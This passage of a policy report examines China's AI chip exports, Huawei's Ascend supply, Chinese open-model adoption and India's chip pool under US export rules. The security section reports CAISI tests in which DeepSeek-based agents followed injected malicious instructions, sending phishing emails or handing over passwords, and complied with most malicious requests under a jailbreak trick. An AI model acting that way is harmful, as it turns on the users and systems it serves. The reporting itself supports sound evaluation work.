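The chip's value therefore depends on what the buyer uses it for. Epoch assumes a price of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. A buyer would need nearly seven 950DTs, at about $135,000, to match one B300 in low-precision arithmetic, but only two, at $40,000, to match its bandwidth. A hospital group that wants to run a model someone else has trained could find the Chinese chip competitive, at least on paper, but a company that wants to train its own would not.

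Electricity narrows the appeal further. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite photographs of its cooling equipment and estimates of chip sales to infer what was inside. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together equal 81,000 H100s. The range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the middle figure is only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the computers there draw 170 megawatts:

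170,000 kW ÷ 81,000 ≈ 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent.

An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts even with cooling, which the Horinger figure leaves out. The next building, which Epoch expects to hold 950DTs, would need about 3.6 kilowatts on the same measure. This is manageable for Huawei in Inner Mongolia, where power is plentiful, but it would be a much bigger problem in a country already short of electricity.

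Software used to be the strongest reason to avoid Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI has described the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia. Running finished models has gone better. Huawei said it had "fully adapted" its large Ascend systems to DeepSeek's V4 model within hours of the release, and DeepSeek has since published tools that let programmers use the same Python interface for Nvidia and Ascend chips. In December 2026 TechNode reported that Ascend 950s were already serving substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Tom's Hardware reported that a Huawei-led team has also done post-training, the later and lighter stage of training, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs.

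So Goodrich's doubt that a Thai company could rework its programs for Huawei's tools has less force than it did in January 2025 if the company only wants to run a popular Chinese model. For anything unusual, it would still need scarce engineers. Huawei counts 5,270 monthly active developers on its AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

### Demand inside China

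Huawei has little commercial reason to look for customers abroad. It had sold out of its Ascend 910C chip in China by August 2026 (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). Huxiu, citing Reuters, reports that quoted prices for the 950DT rose by 20% to 50% in two months, and that the 950PR went from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000 yuan (roughly $11,000). More expensive memory caused much of the increase, but a company with unsold stock could not have passed that cost on so easily.

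Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told reporters in September that supply fell far short of Chinese demand and that Huawei therefore had no plan for a full overseas expansion, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of the session, *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达* (2026). Huxiu's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026) reports that he expected the world's supply of AI chips to catch up with demand around 2029, and China's later. Xu has an interest in hurrying his suppliers, which he did at the same session, but no obvious interest in telling foreign buyers to stay away.

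Chinese companies also want American chips. From December 2025 to May 2026, Washington approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to them, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). If most were H200s, they have about as much computing power as all the chips Huawei makes in a year. Few seem to have arrived by the summer. In the quarter to July, sales under these licences brought Nvidia less than 1% of its $89 billion data centre revenue. One reason is that the two governments gave contradictory orders. Washington required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing reportedly told Chinese companies to use Nvidia chips mainly in their overseas operations, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites the Financial Times.

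China even imports computing power over the network. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade site's summary of a South China Morning Post report, reports that Chinese companies rent computing power abroad equal to about 1 million H100s in 2026, with 2.8 million expected by the end of 2027. They rent more computing power abroad than Huawei makes in a year. That forecast came a few weeks before BIS restricted such rentals. If the new rule works, some of the demand will return to China and compete for Ascend chips. Malaysian operators will then find it harder to get Huawei hardware, even though the rule gives them a reason to want it.

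American chip sales to China could increase what Chinese companies can supply abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, and thinks Chinese companies could then build data centres around the world. Using Nvidia chips at home could also free more of Huawei's Ascend chips for export to countries such as Indonesia. Washington's policy toward China may therefore affect whether Chinese suppliers replace American ones in non-aligned states more than its policy toward those states does.

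### Ascend chips outside China

The public record of Ascend chips abroad is short, and most of it concerns plans:

- In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced an installation of 3,000 Ascend chips, then withdrew the announcement.
- In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering a few thousand of its older 910Bs to buyers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. It had not closed a deal.
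- In June 2026 the head of Huawei Cloud in Latin America said the company was considering Ascend chips for the region, according to Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.
- In September 2026 Malaysia was weighing Huawei chips for a $494 million national AI project, as Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, reported. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) named Egypt as another market that Huawei was exploring.
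- The same month, Xu said that Huawei had tested and supplied Ascend systems in a few countries with a great need for them, in very small amounts.
- On 30 November 2026 Huawei Cloud put its Ascend 950 computing service on sale to overseas customers, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

None of these is a contract with a named buyer. Xu's remark is the only evidence of working installations, and he didn't name the countries. They might be non-aligned states trying a second supplier, which would fit Brad Smith's account of nervous customers. They might equally be states such as Russia, which can't legally buy Nvidia's chips and so aren't evidence about the middle tier.

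The November launch seems at odds with *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026), published two months earlier. Renting may explain the launch, because Huawei keeps the chips it rents out and can give the capacity to Chinese customers when a foreign contract ends. Huawei has not said where the chips for overseas customers are. If they are in China, a bank in São Paulo could use Ascend chips without any of them leaving the country.

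DeepSeek already offers something close to this. When it released V4 in April 2026, it charged $3.48 per million output tokens for the larger version and expected to cut the price as Huawei made more Ascend 950s, according to Fortune (2026). A foreign developer who sends requests to DeepSeek's own service may be using Ascend chips without knowing it. Such a service is probably the easiest way for China to export computing power, though it doesn't help a government that wants to keep its data within its borders.

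### The American warning about Ascend

A buyer who found Ascend chips for sale would also have to consider American law. On 13 May 2025, the day it withdrew the tier rule, BIS announced guidance that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls. It soon replaced that sentence in its press release with a milder warning to industry about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, "including specific Huawei Ascend chips".

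The guidance named the 910B, 910C and 910D. Its argument had three steps. First, American controls cover some chips made abroad if the makers used American software or equipment, as nearly all do. Second, Huawei has been on the American blacklist since 2019, so its suppliers needed a licence to make such chips for it, and BIS presumed that they did not have one. Third, the export rules forbid anyone to buy, use, move or service an item while knowing that somebody broke the rules to make it. The first version of the press release had stated BIS's presumption as law and applied it to every user in the world.

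The list predates the 950, but the reasoning seems to cover it. A 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 8,000, well above the 4,800 at which the American controls on advanced chips begin.

China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce the American measure might be breaking Chinese law. An operator with customers in both countries could in theory face American penalties for using the chips and Chinese penalties for refusing them on American instructions.

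Because of the warning, either fear of Washington or a shortage in China could explain why few Ascend chips have gone abroad. Shortage seems the better explanation, because Huawei's chairman gives it and prices in China support it. Fear probably matters most for operators that also want Nvidia chips or American bank loans. Malaysia was still considering Huawei's offer more than a year after the warning.

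### How a Digital Silk Road project gets paid for

The Digital Silk Road began as part of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure abroad. China proposed an "information Silk Road" of cables and networks in a March 2015 planning document. Xi Jinping called it a "digital Silk Road" at the first Belt and Road summit in May 2017, when he added AI and cloud computing. Beijing publishes no list of its projects, and companies often attach the label to ordinary sales, so any total for the programme is a guess.

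In a typical government project, Huawei or another Chinese company first works out a plan with a ministry or a state telecoms operator, often without an open tender. The government then asks the Export-Import Bank of China for a loan, which usually requires Chinese firms to do the work and supply at least half of the goods. The bank pays the contractor directly as building proceeds, and the borrower's finance ministry repays the bank. Senegal's national data centre, which opened in 2021, used Huawei equipment and Chinese loan finance.

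The terms can matter more than the price of the equipment. The bank's cheapest loans have often charged about 2% over 20 years, with no repayment of principal for the first five or so. On $100 million repaid in equal yearly instalments after that, the interest comes to about

5 × $2 million + $16 million = $26 million.

At 8%, which a government with a weak credit rating might pay on the bond market, it would come to $104 million. A rival supplier without cheap finance would have to give away more than three quarters of its equipment to make up the difference. The American export programme now offers loans and guarantees for the same reason.

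The best data on the Digital Silk Road's share of Chinese lending cover Africa. Boston University's database records about $182 billion in Chinese loans there from 2000 to 2023, of which roughly $16 billion, or 9%, went to information and communications technology. Most of that paid for phone networks and fibre cables. Data centres got much less, and those that governments built were for storing records, not for training AI.

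This lending has also shrunk, from a peak of more than $28 billion in 2016 to about $2 billion in 2024 by the same database's count, after several borrowers ran into debt trouble. Chinese officials now prefer what Xi calls "small and beautiful" projects, and Chinese companies invest more of their own money. A modest AI data centre would be large by that standard. Ten thousand 950DTs would cost $200 million, excluding buildings and power lines, which is about a tenth of 2024 lending to the whole continent. They would supply the equivalent of 5,000 H100s, a tenth of what the tier rule would have allowed one country.

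### Chinese cloud regions

Chinese cloud companies have spread further than Chinese chips. The table gives some of their main openings in states that deal with both powers.

| Country | Company | Region opened |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Alibaba | 2016 |
| Malaysia | Alibaba | 2017 |
| India | Alibaba | 2018 (closed 2024) |
| Indonesia | Alibaba | 2018 |
| Indonesia | Huawei | 2022 |
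| Thailand | Huawei | 2018 |
| Thailand | Alibaba | 2022 |
| South Africa | Huawei | 2019 |
| Brazil | Huawei | by 2021 |
| Saudi Arabia | Alibaba, in a joint venture | 2022 |
| Saudi Arabia | Huawei | 2023 |
| Egypt | Huawei | 2024 |

All of these openings came before the tier rule, and more than half came before the first chip controls of October 2022. A quota on Nvidia chips therefore cannot explain why Alibaba opened in Kuala Lumpur in 2017. Alibaba also closed in Mumbai and left India six months before Washington put the country in the middle tier.

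Many cloud regions sell only storage and ordinary servers, not AI computing. The Chinese AI regions abroad in the Oxford census probably ran mostly on Nvidia chips. Beijing's reported instruction to keep those chips for overseas operations supports this inference.

Chinese cloud companies are finding it harder to use American chips abroad, now that the November 2026 rule covers large rentals as well as purchases. To expand, Alibaba will have to get licences, use older hardware or install Chinese chips. Huawei, which faced American restrictions earlier, has already started selling its own Ascend chips. The number of Ascend chips in overseas Chinese clouds could grow even if no foreign government chooses them. Anyone who counts those chips in 2027 will need to distinguish between host-country demand and chips that Chinese companies used because of American restrictions.

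### How reliable Chinese supply would be

A state that buys from China to escape American export controls is still buying from a country that has its own. In 2025 Beijing restricted exports of rare earth metals during its trade dispute with Washington, and buyers in countries outside the dispute also had to apply for licences. TechNode reported new controls on certain robots on 1 December 2026.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or programming interface, according to AsiaOne's report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source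 exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export. Until it finalises the list, exporters have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

The draft places fewer limits on access over the internet, which is the easiest form to cut off. A Kenyan ministry could use a restricted Chinese model online without approval, but it might need Beijing's permission to have the supplier install the same model in Nairobi. Washington's tier rule made a similar distinction for closed American models.

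Huawei's customers may also face ordinary delays. Xu said in September that large systems based on the 950DT were still in testing and would ship in volume at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Buyers of the 910C may struggle to find spare parts, because its memory comes from a stockpile that is nearly gone. If supplies are short, Huawei might also fill an order from a Chinese AI lab before repairing a cluster in Cairo, since its chairman has said that Chinese customers come first.

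## How widely Chinese open models are used, and what they run on

Chinese companies can export models far more easily than chips. Copying a file costs almost nothing, so Alibaba can supply its Qwen models to developers in Nairobi without reducing the supply in China. By most measures, Chinese open-weight models are now used more than American ones. But nobody can directly count the users of a model that anyone may download, so researchers count downloads, adapted versions, text processed through online services, or chatbot users. The size of China's lead and which Chinese developer ranks first depend on the measure used.

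### Downloads

Most developers get open models from the website of Hugging Face, an American company. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses the company's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts each user at most once a day. It excludes downloads of models that are a year old or more, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses.

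By this count, the Chinese and American shares were both small, because more than half of recent downloads were of models uploaded by individuals and online groups. Many of these uploads are compressed or converted copies of large companies' models. A download of a volunteer group's copy of Qwen, for example, doesn't count toward China's share.

Other counts from the same website put China much higher. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports figures for popular new models only. Hugging Face (2026) published its own figure for China in March, and daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the corresponding US figure. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading language models and excludes image generators and other kinds of AI.

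| Count | Period | Chinese share | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, all kinds of model | August 2024–August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| The Decoder, popular new models | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Hugging Face | February 2025–February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Lambert and Brand, leading language models | November 2023–March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

Qwen accounts for most of the Chinese lead, with 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads that Lambert and Brand counted. In 2026, up to August, Qwen models had about 2.05 billion downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), an article from China's trade promotion council. The figure of 3 billion in Fortune (2026) covers all years and platforms, so comparing it with the Google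 and Meta figures would exaggerate Qwen's lead.

Automated tests inflate all these numbers, especially for small models, because a test may download a model again each time a programmer changes some code. About 75% of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's count were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as everything from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Across the website, models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of downloads and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. A very small model can sort emails or run on a phone, but it doesn't compete with Claude or GPT.

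Among large models, the Chinese lead is much less clear. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found that Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads a month after its release as OpenAI's open model gpt-oss had at the same age. Lambert and Brand, who compare models of similar size, found that after six months the larger gpt-oss had 20 times the downloads needed to rank among the ten most popular models in its class.

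These counts classify a download by where the model's developer is based, so they can't show how many Indians or Kenyans use Chinese models. Hugging Face also reports that people typically use models from their own region most, which suggests that part of China's lead comes from developers in China downloading Chinese models.

### Models built on Qwen

A developer who adapts Qwen to write Swahili or read invoices can publish the result as a new model. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 of these derivatives in March 2026, or over 200,000 including every model tagged with the Qwen name. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's summer figure of 151,448. By the end of November the number had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

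Lambert and Brand excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads, as well as copies that only change the file format. On this stricter count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. All Chinese developers together had 70%, so other Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Kimi, accounted for only about 1%.

Derivatives are better evidence of adoption than downloads, because someone spent time making each one. But a hobbyist's experiment counts as much as a model that runs a bank's call centre. Most models on Hugging Face get very little use, and 85.6% have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total.

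### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is an online marketplace through which developers send requests to many companies' models. It records the tokens each model processes, which measure use better than downloads do. According to Lambert and Brand, Chinese models' share of tokens among each month's ten most used open models rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

The share is much smaller if closed models such as Claude are included. A study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of all tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% at times in 2025. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* presents this as a share of worldwide use, but the data come from one marketplace.

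In July 2026 Chinese models processed about 60% of the tokens that American companies sent through OpenRouter, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. A year earlier the share was below 10%. These companies faced no chip quota and could buy any American model on sale, so lack of access can't explain why they switched.

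Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter data because its customers are a small group and the figures favour models that are hard to get elsewhere. A company that uses only OpenAI's models can buy from OpenAI directly, while one that compares prices every week has a reason to use a marketplace. Token counts also favour cheap models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending. Its customers therefore paid, per token, about

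(0.50 ÷ 0.12) ÷ (0.50 ÷ 0.88) ≈ 7 times

as much as everyone else on the marketplace. Chinese developers can thus process most of the text while American ones earn most of the money.

### Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek use

Microsoft is the main source of country figures. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), who work at the company, estimate the share of working-age people in 147 economies who use AI tools. They adjust Microsoft's anonymous usage data for access to devices and for use on phones.

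Microsoft also used its data to estimate DeepSeek's market share at the end of 2025. eMarketer's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world* gives 89% for China, 56% for Belarus, 49% for Cuba and about 43% for Russia. Cloud Wars reports 11% to 20% across large parts of Africa. According to Global Advisors (2026), Microsoft estimated that Africans used DeepSeek at two to four times the rate of people in other regions, and attributed this to free access and partnerships.

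The African shares do not mean that a fifth of Africans use DeepSeek. If 10% of a country's working-age people use AI and DeepSeek has 15% of that market, its users are roughly

0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%

of working-age people. The estimate is also less certain where most people go online by phone, because it depends more on Microsoft's adjustments. Microsoft sells competing products, though it had little commercial reason to exaggerate DeepSeek's success except when lobbying against chip limits.

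DeepSeek did best where American companies were absent. ClickOrlando (2026) reports that DeepSeek use surged in Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, where American services face restrictions or the authorities limit foreign technology. This supports the claim that people who can't get American AI will use Chinese AI. But these countries faced much broader restrictions than a cap on chips, and even there DeepSeek often had only about half the market. Its share was far lower in African countries in the rule's middle tier, where people could still use American chatbots.

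Another explanation is that Huawei and other Chinese companies sold phones with DeepSeek as the default chatbot. In many places where they did, DeepSeek's share was higher. People who use it for that reason may never have compared it with ChatGPT, and their government's access to Nvidia chips probably didn't affect which chatbot they use.

### Why the rankings differ

A month of imaginary activity shows how the measures can disagree:

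| Activity | Downloads | OpenRouter tokens | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automated test fetches a small Qwen model 10,000 times | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| A bank downloads a DeepSeek model once and uses it to answer a million customers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One programmer's AI agent uses Kimi through OpenRouter | 0 | 2 billion | 0 |
| A million people open DeepSeek's app | 0 | 0 | 1 million |

Which Chinese open model leads depends on whether one counts downloads, tokens or chatbot users, and the leader on any of these measures may not have the most valuable application. Qwen had by far the most downloads in early 2026, but in January DeepSeek led the open models on OpenRouter with 31.1% of their tokens. Xiaomi had 27.2% with a model it had released only the month before. RAND's study of AI market share uses website visits, so it would miss people who use a model through another company's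 service, such as a bank's customers.

The number of people who send their data to DeepSeek's servers matters most for a government that fears dependence on China. Counts of derivative models are more useful for predicting which models local software companies will build on.

### The quality gap

Chinese open models are the most widely used partly because the best of them are better than the best American ones. Lambert and Brand found that the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in late 2024, both on benchmarks and in blind comparisons by users, and stayed ahead into early 2026. The lead in quality was smaller than the lead in use, but developers tend to pick the best open model available, so a slightly better model can attract most of them.

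The best open models still trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months, and Hugging Face's fall report puts it at two to five. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. According to its September figures, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index and cost 60% as much, though the gap changes with every release.

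The delay may be longer on unfamiliar tasks. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not. CAISI saw a similar pattern in 2026 with DeepSeek V4, which roughly matched the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report but did worse on some of CAISI's own tests of reasoning, software engineering and hacking. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek looked weak.

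### Security, censorship and cost

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports CAISI's most detailed public comparison, from September 2025. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to GovConExec's *NIST Review*.

In one security test, evaluators gave AI agents, which carry out tasks such as answering email, malicious instructions meant to divert them from their work. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were 12 times more likely to follow them than agents using leading American models. Some sent phishing emails or handed over passwords in the simulation. In another test, evaluators used a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards, and R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8%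 for the American models.

The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A company in Cairo might therefore hardly notice the censorship that a Chinese-speaking customer in Kuala Lumpur would encounter.

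The September 2025 evaluation found that one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average. But CAISI's evaluation of V4 found that DeepSeek's model cost less than others of similar ability. CAISI belongs to the department that restricts chip exports and promotes American AI abroad, so it has an institutional interest in finding faults in Chinese models. Its criticisms are more credible because it also published a result in DeepSeek's favour.

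The security figures are for models more than a year old, and newer ones may do better or worse. Buyers often have little official evidence to rely on. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then sat inside the government. A company that hosts the model itself keeps its data away from DeepSeek, but it still has to guard against hijacking and censorship, because both weaknesses are in the model's weights.

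### SEA-LION's move to Qwen

The best-known case of a national programme adopting a Chinese model comes from Singapore, which was in the tier rule's middle tier. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, makes SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, by adapting existing models instead of training its own from scratch. *SEA-LION* (2025) describes versions based on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2.

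In November 2025 AI Singapore released a version of its language model built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and TechNode (2025) reported that the programme had switched from Meta's models. Alibaba had trained the base model on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, then trained it further on 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. AI Singapore supplied regional data and tested the result. The model ranked first on a Southeast Asian language benchmark among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. According to Alibaba Cloud, it could also run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, which matters in places with few data centres.

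AI Singapore kept using American models, though. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists versions built on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and a fourth open model. The Gemma 3 version ranked first for Tamil and Filipino, according to Google DeepMind. AI Singapore has also continued with Qwen, and its *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* describes a later model that uses Qwen3.6.

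The programme's leaders gave language and regional development as reasons for their choices. Leslie Teo, who runs its AI products, said in Alibaba Cloud's announcement that the collaboration would make AI more representative of Southeast Asia. William Tjhi, the programme's head of AI, had earlier given a more technical reason for using Gemma. He said in Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* that Gemma's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, suited the region's languages better than other tokenizers did. A tokenizer designed mainly for English may break a Thai word into many pieces, which makes the model slower and more expensive to use.

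Neither man mentioned American chip policy, but their statements appeared in suppliers' publicity, where partners would be unlikely to complain about Washington, so the omission is weak evidence about their motives. The timing is more informative, because AI Singapore released the Qwen version six months after the US government stopped applying the tier rule. The rule had exempted open weights anyway, and AI Singapore kept making versions based on American models.

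### Who gains when a firm runs Qwen on American chips

Suppose a retailer in Jakarta downloads a small Qwen model and runs it on a rented Nvidia B200 in an American company's data centre. At the rental price used earlier, the retailer pays about $6,950 a month. All of that goes to the cloud company, which has already paid Nvidia for the chip. Alibaba, which developed Qwen, earns nothing and can't see the retailer's customer data or switch the model off. The US government, however, could order the cloud company to stop serving the retailer.

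China's gains are less direct. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a cycle in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. Developers who adapt Qwen find bugs and publish better versions, which Alibaba can study without paying for the work. They also get used to Alibaba's products and may become cloud customers. And the model's political omissions reach users in Jakarta without any Chinese company running a service there.

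This cycle works only if improvements become public, and the retailer has no reason to publish its own. American companies can also use the improvements that are published. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the open models over 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted or converted Chinese models. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 models that year, many of them optimised for their own chips. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the spread of Chinese models because their users need chips to run them.

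### CUDA, CANN and models tuned for Ascend

A model's weights are numbers. To produce an answer, a chip performs a long series of operations on them, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Each operation needs a small program, called a kernel, that suits the chip. Nvidia's CUDA platform provides libraries of fast, ready-made kernels and tools for writing new ones. CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks) provides the same for Huawei's Ascend chips.

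Few companies that use AI work with either platform directly. Their engineers write programs in PyTorch, a widely used toolkit, or load a finished model into serving software such as vLLM, which calls the right kernels. If good CANN kernels exist for every operation in Qwen, moving the model from Nvidia to Ascend may require only a different version of the serving software. If a kernel is missing or slow, the company needs one of the scarce engineers who can write it.

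Developers can tune a model for Ascend by choosing operations and number formats that the chip handles well. In August 2025, DeepSeek said that a number format in its V3.1 model was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips, though the model could still run on Nvidia hardware. Hugging Face reports that most models are optimised for Nvidia and that some Chinese developers are adding support for domestic chips.

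So far, tuning Chinese models for Huawei's Ascend chips has given buyers another choice of chip without ending support for Nvidia. It makes Ascend more attractive to companies that can get the chips, but it doesn't oblige anyone who downloads DeepSeek to buy from Huawei. Chinese developers would lose most of their potential foreign users if they stopped supporting Nvidia, since nearly all the AI chips in large public clouds are American. They would have less reason to keep supporting Nvidia if Huawei began exporting chips in large numbers.

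### Where lock-in could arise

Users can replace an open model fairly easily. Meta's models had 37.4% of the open-model tokens in Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data in January 2025 and none by August. A company that has adapted a model has more work to redo, but even this can be affordable. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so repeating SEA-LION's extra training on another 32-billion-parameter model would need about

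6 × 32 billion × 100 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²² operations.

An H100 working at 40% of its rated speed would take about 13,500 hours, at a cost of roughly $40,000 at $3 an hour. Collecting and checking the regional text probably costs more, but AI Singapore can reuse that text with any base model. This helps explain how it can maintain both Chinese and American versions.

Dependence is more likely to come from the services around a model. If the Jakarta retailer uses Qwen through Alibaba Cloud, it may also store its customer records there and connect its agents to Alibaba's databases and security tools. Replacing the model would then be easier than moving the records and rebuilding those connections. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes Alibaba's open releases as part of an infrastructure strategy, and a cloud company has good reason to give away models that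 bring in customers. Amazon and Microsoft can compete for the same customers by hosting Qwen too.

Alibaba can also keep its best models closed, as it did with Qwen3-Max in 2025. A customer who starts with a free Qwen model and later needs a stronger one might have to buy access from Alibaba, which would choose the chips the model runs on. If Chinese developers did this with most of their leading models and ran them on Ascend, foreign users would depend on Chinese hardware without buying any chips.

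## India and Brazil under the same tier

India and Brazil are large democracies that belong to BRICS, a group of emerging economies, and deal with both Washington and Beijing. The tier rule gave them the same cap on American chips. But India had banned hundreds of Chinese apps and kept Huawei out of its 5G networks, while Brazil had Huawei equipment in its phone networks and a Huawei cloud region in São Paulo. If a low ranking pushes states toward Chinese suppliers, both countries should have moved that way after January 2025, despite their different starting points.

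### India's complaints about Tier 2

The loudest Indian complaints came from industry. Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, worried most about data centres that need hundreds of thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual AI chips), according to KNN India's *U.S. AI Chip Export Restrictions Threaten India's AI & Tech Growth* (2025). He told Republic World (2025) that uncertainty over licences could hold back large projects, but noted that the incoming Trump administration might amend the rule before it applied. India Seatrade News reported that industry took its concerns to the IT ministry.

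Chandak was right about who would suffer. Reliance, India's largest private company, was planning data centres at Jamnagar on the scale of gigawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, a single gigawatt would power

1,000,000 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 714,000 H100s,

which is more than twice what the rule would have let an approved national operator own in 2027. No Indian university or start-up was likely to come near its limit.

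The ranking also caused some diplomatic unease. In *India faces AI chip hurdle as US export controls test tech ties*, Hsiao described concern that the rule would damage US-India relations, already complicated by India's ties with Russia. But the Indian government responded by asking for better terms. When Prime Minister Narendra Modi met President Trump in Washington on 13 February 2025, with the rule still pending, the two leaders promised a joint plan to build large-scale US-origin AI infrastructure in India.

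### The IndiaAI chip pool

The Indian government runs a public pool of AI chips under the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of about ₹10,370 crore (roughly $1.2 billion) that it approved in March 2024. Companies bid to supply the chips at an hourly price, and the government pays part of the bill for start-ups, researchers and public bodies rather than buying the chips itself.

| Date | Chips in the pool |
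|---|---|
| January 2025 | 18,693 |
| May 2025 | more than 34,000 |
| March 2026 | 38,231 |
| Target announced in February 2026 | 58,000 |

The January figure comes from Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), and the May figure comes from the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). A minister gave parliament the March 2026 total, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Elets eGov reported the target.

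The pool of chips in India's public programme nearly doubled over roughly the period when the tier rule looked likely to apply. Business Standard names Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google as the manufacturers, all of them American. John Villasenor, writing for Brookings, had named India and Brazil among the countries capable of building supply chains outside American control. India's public programme instead committed to more American chips.

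The cap would hardly have affected it. The first round included 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s, which have the same TPP:

14,376 × 15,800 ≈ 227 million TPP,

or 29% of India's cap of 790 million. If all 38,231 chips in the later pool were as powerful as an H100, they would use about 76% of it. The real figure is probably lower, because the pool includes many weaker chips and some orders would have qualified for the small-order exception. The planned 58,000 chips could have exceeded the basic cap, though not the doubled one that India could have had by signing an agreement with Washington.

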